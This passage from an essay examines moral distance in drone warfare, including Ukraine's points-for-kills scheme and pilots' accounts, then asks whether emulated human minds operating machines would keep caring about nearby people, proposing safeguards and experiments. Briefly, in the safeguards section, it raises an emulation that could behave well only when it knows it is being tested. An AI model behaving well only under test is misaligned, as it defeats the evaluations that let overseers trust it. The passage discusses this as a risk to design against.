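Officials defend the scheme as a way to spend scarce resources well. Successful units receive more equipment and choose it themselves, and the ministry learns which drones work in battle. Some soldiers also defend it. Volodymyr, of the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade, told the BBC that points help his unit replace what it loses. A soldier with the call sign Jack said that his comrades were worn out and nothing else really motivated them any more.

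They also argue that the scheme produces accurate information. In *Ukrainian drones wiped out record 25,000 Russian troops in October* (Kizilov, 2025), Zelensky says the month's figure of 25,000 dead is exact because the programme has video of every case. He puts deaths without video at another 2,000 to 3,000. Video is better evidence than a pilot's word, but it can't always show whether a man lying still is dead. Emil Kastehelmi of Black Bird Group, a Finnish team of military analysts, told the Post that Ukraine's casualty reports do not separate the dead from the wounded.

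Checking the videos also gives people outside the unit a second look at each strike. The Predator crew in Uruzgan would have benefited from a second look if they had taken it seriously. In Ukraine, however, the analysts see the footage after the strike, when they can correct the score but cannot save someone the pilot misidentified.

The requirement to film kills as proof also gives units a reason to look at the aftermath, and Bandura would expect that to make the consequences harder to ignore. But someone who films a body to prove a claim may see it mainly as evidence.

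The critics include soldiers. One who called himself Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that they attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. He blamed a "twisted mental habit of turning everything into profit". Stun called the scheme "a brutal game", although his regiment competes in it.

Dymytro's complaint about vehicles suggests a worse possibility, that units might gain points by striking wounded soldiers again. In autumn 2025, killing a soldier earned four points more than wounding one. The laws of war forbid attacks on soldiers too badly wounded to fight. Dymytro did not accuse anyone of such attacks, but the point values did not discourage them.

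The ministry has also considered awarding points when Russian soldiers kill themselves under pressure from drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine may award drone-purchase points when Russian soldiers kill themselves*. Fedorov said Ukraine receives video of such deaths every day, often of men whom drones have wounded or surrounded. He blamed Moscow for sending them forward with little training and no chance of evacuation, and for forbidding surrender. But a pilot might be able to persuade a surrounded soldier to surrender, and awarding points for his suicide would weaken the incentive to try.

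When the New York Times asked Fedorov whether the scheme might be dehumanising, he replied that the inhumane thing was starting a full-scale war in the 21st century. His reply resembles what Bandura called advantageous comparison, though the comparison may well be fair, since Russia started the war. The reply still doesn't answer the question, because a country can be right to defend itself and also adopt a scheme that makes its soldiers less careful about whom they kill.

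### What pilots say about killing

Rubik's unit followed one Russian infantryman for weeks and heard details of his personal life on intercepted radio messages. "We killed him. My soul felt a bit empty," Rubik told AFP. He knew how many points the man was worth and said the war left no room for mercy. He still felt something about the killing despite the reward, though not enough to keep him from doing it.

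Lafayette, a 37-year-old pilot who worked in IT before the war, was very proud that the Achilles regiment had made the league table. When he tried to think like a civilian again, he found it "a bit cringe" and said it stung a little. His reaction seems to depend on whose standards he applies, and a questionnaire given only during service might miss this.

Other accounts sound more like detachment. Vovchenko laughed when he told hromadske that he had stopped counting after about 200 dead Russians. In Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024), a team watches a bomb hit a Russian soldier in the snow, celebrates briefly and moves on to other attacks. The team's commander, Pip, said each kill left one fewer Russian to threaten Ukraine's defences. A laugh may express numbness, bravado or discomfort with the question. People also cheer when they remove a threat to their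 friends, whether with a drone or a rifle.

Watching people closely can also make pilots angrier. Viktor, a Ukrainian soldier in his fourth year of the war, told Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) about a Russian who stood by while a fellow soldier burned, then rode off on a bicycle. Ukrainian forces later killed the man. "Whom are we even fighting?" Viktor asked. He clearly saw the Russian as a person who could have helped, and condemned him for not doing so. This fits Rai, Valdesolo and Graham's finding that people can want to hurt someone they see as fully human if they think he deserves it.

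These interviews show that pride, emptiness, excitement and contempt all occur among Ukrainian drone troops, but not how common each one is. Journalists choose whom to quote, and soldiers who speak in the middle of a war have reasons to sound resolute.

### How little research there is

No survey has yet given a reliable rate of PTSD, guilt or numbness among Ukrainian FPV pilots. The American and British surveys of drone crews are no substitute, because those crews mostly worked in safety.

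The closest study is by Veteran Hub (2026), a Ukrainian organisation that supports veterans and describes drone operators' experience as under-researched. Between March and May 2026 it interviewed 39 former operators in depth about their return to civilian life. Twenty-seven of them had been in combat before they worked with drones. The sample included seven operators who had never flown strike missions, for comparison with those who had.

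Such interviews can reveal problems that a checklist would miss, but groups this small can't establish how common those problems are. The study covers only people who had left the forces within the previous two years. Some may have left because of injury or illness, so the group may not be typical of pilots still flying. The 27 with earlier combat experience may also carry distress from that time.

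Shvets, Kalnysh and Maltsev gave a questionnaire to 41 male military operators of light drones, aged 20 to 35, for *The Influence of Occupational Factors on Psycho-emotional Strain in External Pilots* (2023). They published the study in a Ukrainian medical journal early that year, more than a year before the points system began, so it can't show how scoring affects pilots.

Xue and colleagues cite a rate of 21.5 per cent for complex PTSD among Ukrainian personnel exposed to combat. Complex PTSD adds lasting problems with emotions, self-image and relationships to the usual symptoms of PTSD. The figure covers combat troops in general, not just drone pilots. The NATO Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Drones and the psyche* states that unmanned technology has not reduced the psychological burden of war. To support that claim for Ukraine, researchers would need to compare pilots with infantrymen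 who had spent as long under fire. To find out how the points affect pilots, they would also need to know how each unit's rewards had changed and whether its pilots had become quicker to strike or less willing to accept a surrender.

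## An emulated mind that operates machines in the physical world

Unlike a drone pilot, an emulated human mind could only ever act on the physical world through machines. Some researchers have nevertheless suggested giving emulations jobs with a lot of responsibility.

In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon presented joint work with Carl Shulman on using emulations to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. She thinks that most of the ways a powerful AGI might change the world would kill us, and that an AGI that leaves us alive would be hard to design. Emulations would be more familiar because each would copy a particular person, including that person's values. They could also think faster than living people. If one project led its rivals by four years and its emulations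 ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would have the equivalent of 4,000 years to work out safety measures.

Salamon said that emulations would "maybe" care about the rest of us, and concluded only that the idea deserved investigation. The plan depends heavily on whether they would care, because emulations that designed safety measures would be making decisions for billions of people they knew only as data, and any machines they controlled could injure people nearby.

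### What today's brain models leave out

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The most advanced results come from small animals. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans* that include a simulated body reproduce some of its behaviours. Researchers have mapped all the connections in several adult fruit fly brains, and models built from those maps reproduce the activity of known circuits. They have also imaged whole brains of zebrafish larvae but are still correcting the resulting maps. In mice, they can record from about a million cortical neurons at once. Nobody has yet simultaneously recorded every signal from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain.

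Two of the gaps matter especially for moral engagement. Most models omit neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as serotonin change how large groups of neurons respond, and they seldom connect the brain to a body in surroundings that react to it. A drunk man has the same wiring as when he is sober, but he may care less about whom he hurts. An emulation with the right wiring but the wrong chemistry could differ from its original in a similar way. The economist Robin Hanson, writing in the magazine Extropy (1994), thought that most early emulations would get details such as the hormonal control of emotion wrong, and would go mad or attempt suicide.

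Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so a model can count as an emulation and still be a poor copy. They don't discuss whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality. The arguments below make the generous assumption that it would.

### A robot body, a virtual office and a faster clock

Linssen and Lemmens (2016) argue in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* that an uploaded mind would still need some kind of body, because human thought depends so much on the parts of the brain that handle perception and movement. That body could be a robot or a simulation, and the choice would affect how the mind encounters other people.

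Suppose first that the emulation runs at human speed and has a robot body with good cameras, microphones and a sense of touch. It can walk round a table, hear someone cry out and ask what is wrong, and that person can look back at it. People adapt to such bodies quickly. Linssen and Lemmens cite a report that when someone holds a robot over a cliff, the person controlling it has the same skin response as they would if their own body were in danger. Delay, or any mismatch between what the operator sees and feels, spoils this sense of being there. The skin response also shows only that operators fear for the robot as if it were themselves, not that they would fear for somebody standing beside it.

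The body's appearance could matter too. In virtual-reality experiments that Linssen and Lemmens describe, people changed their attitudes and behaviour to suit the appearance of their avatar. An emulation working through an armoured machine might therefore behave differently from a copy of the same person working through a robot nurse.

A virtual office would give the emulation much less contact with people. It would have a simulated body and sit at a simulated desk, perhaps among other emulations, while it ran the lifting arms in a real warehouse through camera feeds. This resembles Brandon Bryant's container, except that the office is simulated too. Hanson pointed out that a virtual world for leisure can look however its users like, whereas one for work has to reflect the things they are working on. But it needs to reflect them only as far as the job requires. To move crates safely, the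 emulation must know where the warehouse staff are standing, but a coloured dot for each person would be enough, so it could work there for years without seeing their faces.

The third possibility is to run the mind 1,000 times faster, with either kind of body. Hanson calculated that a physical body able to keep up with a mind running at about 260 times human speed would be 7 millimetres tall, roughly a person's height divided by 260, and would use so much power for its size that it would glow. By the same rule, a body for a mind running 1,000 times faster would be less than 2 millimetres tall. You would seem to it to be barely moving even if it stood on the table next to you, so a difference in speed can separate a mind from people without any screen.

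### How long two seconds would last

An event's duration for a fast mind is its ordinary duration multiplied by the mind's speed relative to a human's. At 1,000 times human speed, two seconds become 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

| Outside event | Time outside | Time for the fast mind |
|---|---|---|
| One frame of a 30-frames-a-second video | 1/30 second | 33 seconds |
| A delay on a long-distance robot link | 1 second | 17 minutes |
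| A car braking hard to a stop | 2 seconds | 33 minutes |
| The end of the missile's flight in Bryant's story, when the child appeared | 7 seconds | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| The missile's whole flight | 16 seconds | 4 hours 27 minutes |
| The wait for tomorrow's newspaper | 1 day | 2.7 years |

This is a great advantage for deliberation. Bryant had a few seconds to recognise a child and steer the missile away, while a fast mind would have nearly two hours. It could study the picture, reread its orders and ask a colleague running at the same speed for a second opinion. The operators of the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft had ten seconds to overrule the computer, which for a fast mind would be 2 hours and 47 minutes. A fast mind could even sleep before deciding, because eight hours of sleep would take 29 seconds of real time.

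But the extra time would bring little extra evidence. The camera delivers 60 frames in two seconds, so the fast mind would receive fewer than two new pictures per minute of its own time. The ground commander in Uruzgan waited almost four hours and was still wrong, because the information he received was wrong. A mind that spent half an hour on 60 frames could make a similar mistake, and might grow more certain each time it reviewed them. The machines would also still respond slowly. If a robot arm took two seconds to stop, the emulation would watch it keep moving for 33 minutes after giving the command.

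The emulation's attention would suffer most. Someone walking at a normal pace would move about 5 centimetres between frames and would seem to take half an hour to cross a small room. A camera that took 30,000 frames a second would make the movement look smooth, but no faster. Hardly anybody could keep watching something so slow, so the emulation would turn to other work and rely on software to alert it. Whoever wrote that software would largely determine which people the emulation noticed. Raw sound would be useless, because a voice that vibrates 200 times a second would seem to vibrate once every five seconds, too slowly to hear. A computer could record a scream and replay it at the right speed, but the scream would already be over by the time the emulation heard it.

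Friendship with people outside would also become difficult. If you took five seconds to answer a question, the emulation would wait 83 minutes for your reply, so it would naturally spend its time with other fast minds. This is a particular problem for Salamon's proposal, because the speed that turns four years into 4,000 would also isolate the emulations from the people they were supposed to protect.

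### Why concern might last

The main argument for expecting concern for others to last is that an emulation reproduces the causes of a person's behaviour. If Maria's brain makes her drop what she is doing when a child cries, a faithful copy of it should make the emulated Maria do the same. Her values would be copied with everything else, so nobody would have to translate them into rules or instructions. She would also remember decades of touching, feeding and arguing with people. Linssen and Lemmens mention that an emulation could instead grow from a simulated cell. The argument is weaker for that kind of emulation because it would never have met anyone in the flesh.

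A faithful copy of Maria keeps her disposition to respond to crying, though, and that disposition needs a trigger. If the software shows the child as a dot, the emulated Maria may do nothing despite having exactly the same values.

A second argument is that people can lose most of their contact with their own bodies and still love others. Someone with a severed spinal cord may feel nothing below the neck and still be a devoted parent. But losing bodily sensation may still weaken concern for others. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 people whose legs were paralysed with 15 people without such injuries. On a standard questionnaire, the paralysed group scored lower for sympathy with others and for taking another person's point of view. The gap in sympathy was about one standard deviation, which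 is large. The paralysed group was also slower to recognise that a picture of a needle in a hand showed something painful, taking 942 milliseconds against 790.

All the paralysed participants also had chronic pain, and those who found it most unpleasant reported the least sympathy. The cause may therefore have been the pain, which an emulation need not have, rather than the missing sensation. An earlier study of people with spinal injuries, which Galli and colleagues cite, found higher scores than usual for taking another's point of view and no other significant difference on the questionnaire. The groups were too small for either result to settle the matter. The comparison is also limited because paralysed people usually live among others who talk to them, touch their faces and need things from them, whereas an emulation in a virtual office would lose direct contact with everybody.

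Drone crews also offer some support, since those who had seen more bystanders die had worse symptoms. In Slater's virtual version of Milgram's experiment, many participants were upset by a victim they knew did not exist.

### Why concern might fade

An emulation would not face the same dangers as the people around its machines. Linssen and Lemmens point out that destroying a robot body need not hurt a mind that controls it from somewhere safe. If sympathy partly depends on knowing that the same thing could happen to you, this safety could weaken it. But the evidence from living operators is mixed. An operator who kills from safety cannot use the excuse "it was him or me", and also does not feel the fear that makes soldiers shoot too soon.

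An emulated mind would also be unable to visit a place to check whether its limited picture of it was right. Reporters in Kabul learned more about the white Corolla by visiting the driver's family and office than the watchers had learned from the air. An emulation could send a robot or telephone somebody, but it would still be relying on a feed. If all its feeds passed through the same company's software, one mistake there could affect everything it knew.

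Unlike drone crews, an emulation may therefore have good reason to think that the people it sees are not real. Salamon imagines developers testing a copy, restarting it from the beginning and testing it again. Suppose they put an emulation through 999 simulated emergencies for every real one, and it cannot tell them apart. When it sees a man trapped under a machine, the odds are 999 to 1 that there is no man. It should still help, because a small chance of a real death matters, but it would be hard to feel urgency the thousandth time. Many of the teachers in Milgram's experiments seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, after a much less convincing deception.

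Meanwhile, the simulated office might feel entirely real. Heft (2023), in *Virtual Embodiment*, uses Maurice Merleau-Ponty's philosophy to argue that a mind transferred completely into a virtual world would acquire a body there and live in terms of that world. He discusses the hero of William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, who shivers on a virtual beach even though he knows it is virtual. For an emulation, a colleague at the next desk would have a warm hand and answer at once, while a warehouse worker would appear in a small, silent window on the wall. If their needs conflicted, the emulation would be more inclined to favor the colleague.

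That is an argument by analogy, and Heft's paper contains no experiments on whom people care about. In Katz's ladybug study, students who used a video link did not find the task significantly less real than students in the room did. But the video-link students were also in a real room, and the task was short.

### People who have never felt pain

Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues studied how people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, perceive pain in others. These people have largely lived without pain, so studying them is a way to test a version of the idea that a mind without a biological body could not really understand what an injury is like.

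In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), patients and a comparison group completed three tasks. The patients judged the pain in spoken descriptions of painful situations as accurately as the comparison group, and were about as likely to recognise pain in a face. But when they watched video clips of injuries in which nobody cried out or grimaced, they gave lower and more variable pain ratings and found the clips less upsetting. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings. Empathy made no such difference in the comparison group, presumably because they knew from their own experience how much the injuries would hurt.

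The review *Walking a fine line* reports that in a later brain-scanning study, seeing someone in pain activated the anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, two regions associated with the unpleasantness of pain, in both the patients and the comparison group. The British Psychological Society adds that patients with higher empathy scores had more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective. Danziger and his colleagues think the patients may have relied on emotion to understand pain they could not simulate physically.

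These results suggest that an emulation without bodily pain could still care about someone else's pain, but might underestimate it when it couldn't see or hear the person react. An emulation with a robot body would see faces and hear voices, the conditions in which the patients did well. In the virtual office, an overhead camera without sound would show a crushed hand and no reaction, much like the clips in which the patients underestimated the pain, and adding a microphone may be enough to fix this.

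An emulated adult would also differ from these patients because it would remember pain. People who stop feeling pain in adulthood may be a closer comparison. The preregistered study *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* tested a much smaller loss of pain. Researchers used a fake painkilling gel to dull pain in the right hands of 45 people, then showed them pictures of injured hands. The participants felt no less empathy for injured right hands than for left ones. However, comparing the two hands could not detect a drop in empathy for both, and the study can't show what happens after years without any pain. An emulation would not have to live without pain, since its designers could route pain signals to it. But Galli's results give them a reason to hesitate, because constant pain might reduce its sympathy for others.

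### What carries over from drone crews

An emulation running at human speed could watch one man for weeks before a strike, as Neal Scheuneman's crews did. For an emulation running about a thousand times faster, three weeks would feel like 57 years, so it would have to read a summary instead. It could not then make the crews' best argument against the charge of detachment, which is that they come to know the people they watch.

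Emulated operators would make almost the same mistakes during a strike as the people they were copied from. The crew in Uruzgan misread poor video because they expected an attack, and faithful copies of them would share those expectations as well as their values.

An emulation's designers might make it keep watching after a strike, like a Reaper crew, or let it lose the picture at once, like an FPV pilot. It might also be unable to learn more by reading the news or talking to a veteran who had been there, as a living pilot could.

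Crews in Nevada are a better guide than pilots in Ukraine because, like an emulation, they face no physical risk. But Linssen and Lemmens quote the researcher Anders Sandberg, who warns that anybody with access to the computer could erase an emulation or change its mental state. It might therefore have more to fear from its employers than from anyone in the warehouse. Many of Milgram's teachers obeyed a man whose only power over them was a few stern phrases, and an emulation whose employer could delete it would be in a much worse position to refuse an order, however strongly it objected.

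Emulations could divide responsibility among copies of one person, much as drone crews divide it among several people. In *Extropy*, Hanson asked which copies should be punished for the crimes of any one of them. A copy might tell itself that another copy had pressed the button. But it would also know that it would probably have done the same, and few members of a drone crew can be as confident of that about each other. We can't predict from the surveys which thought would affect the copy more.

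Ukraine rewards its drone units for each hit. Employers of emulations could go further by choosing which version of a mind to keep. Salamon describes saving a copy at its most productive and restarting it from that point whenever it begins to feel different. If the employer measures productivity by completed tasks, the version it saves may be the one that hesitated least. This could happen even if the person's values never changed, because the employer could keep discarding the days on which those values interfered with the work.

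In surveys of drone crews, longer hours went with worse symptoms, but an emulation that restarted every morning would never burn out. It would also never remember the child it had killed the day before, so it could not become more careful as a result. If it ran without interruption for Salamon's 4,000 years, it would live through about 50 human lifetimes. Hanson thought that uploads might go mad after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. We cannot learn from studies of living people whether he was right, or what would happen to the uploads' concern for strangers.

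### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to show the emulation what its actions do. The video feed should continue, with sound and visible faces, after a machine has touched or injured somebody, and an independent person should report what the camera can't show. If emulations can suffer, this could distress them, because an emulation could not look away unless somebody let it. Giving it the facts and a chance to speak to survivors might achieve more than replaying the worst pictures.

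Another option is for a fast mind to plan at 1,000 times human speed but slow to human speed whenever its machines are near people. If it spent one hour of every outside day at human speed, it would lose only about 4 per cent of its thinking time, and Salamon's 4,000 years would shrink to about 3,800. At human speed it could hold a conversation and hear a shout. It might need to speed up again in an emergency, so the speed limit should allow it to pause and think before an irreversible act.

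Several other measures follow from the differences between emulations and drone crews:

- Developers should label simulated scenes truthfully, at least outside agreed tests, so that the emulation has no reason to doubt the real ones.
- It should be able to question the people its machines affect, and to check a feed against a source that its employer doesn't control.
- An emulation that refuses an order should not risk deletion, and somebody other than its employer should hear its reasons.
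- After an injury, nobody should restart it from an earlier copy without giving it a record of what happened.
- Any measure of its performance should count the actions that it rightly called off.

Labelling every test truthfully makes testing harder, because an emulation that always knows when it is being tested could behave well only then. Developers might tell it in advance that a small, fixed share of scenes would be unlabelled tests. The smaller the share, the less reason it would have to treat a real person as part of a test.

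### Tests with people who control robots

Researchers can already study much of this with living operators. In *From Canada to Japan*, Capy, Kwok and colleagues (2025) had 24 people at the University of Waterloo in Canada use hand-held controllers to make a robot pick up a bottle and move it 40 centimetres. Each participant controlled one robot in the same room and another about 10,000 kilometres away in Japan. Participants watched both robots on a monitor, and a researcher stood by each robot with an emergency button.

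Afterwards, participants rated the experience on seven-point scales. On one, where 1 meant that it felt like a video game, the robot in Japan averaged 4.17 and the one in the room 4.88. On another, where higher numbers meant more worry about accidentally harming the person next to the robot, the averages were 2.71 for Japan and 3.46 for the room. Both differences are in the direction Alston would have expected, but neither was statistically significant. With 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

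The robots were also different models, and the link to Japan had a delay of about a second, so distance was not the only difference. The experiment did not compare a screen with direct sight either, because participants used the monitor even for the robot in the same room. One participant said the distant robot was impressive because of "the concrete knowledge that it was an actual robot". This fits the worry about simulated emergencies, since an emulation might lack that knowledge.

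A better test would have three groups operate the same kind of robot, one seeing it directly, one using a screen in the next room, and one using a screen far away. The robot should be able to do some small, real harm, such as knocking over a model that a person beside it has spent an hour building. Researchers could then ask operators how they feel and count how often they slow down or stop. Researchers could also find out which parts of the channel matter by switching off the sound, hiding the builder's face, or cutting the feed after an accident. They could tell some operators that nine in ten scenes are recordings, and see whether those operators take less care in every scene.

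Part of the fast mind's situation is also easy to reproduce. An operator could do office work in a virtual-reality headset while a small window showed a new frame from a workshop every 33 seconds. A two-second accident, shown in 60 frames, would take 33 minutes to unfold, and researchers could record the frame at which the operator noticed a hand under the press. A second group could see the same frames at normal speed and then have half an hour to decide what to do. If they did much better, that would support slowing a fast mind down when people are near.

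These tests would last hours or months, and the operators would go home afterwards. A longer test could follow people who control robots in a care home for a year, half of whom would meet the residents in person at the start. If that half were still more careful than the others at the end of the year, an emulation's memories of ordinary life might also keep it careful for some time.

With real emulations, researchers could start two copies from the same saved state and give one a rich channel and the other a poor one. No study of living people can match that comparison. But researchers would have to test the original person before mapping the brain's connections, because current mapping methods destroy the brain.
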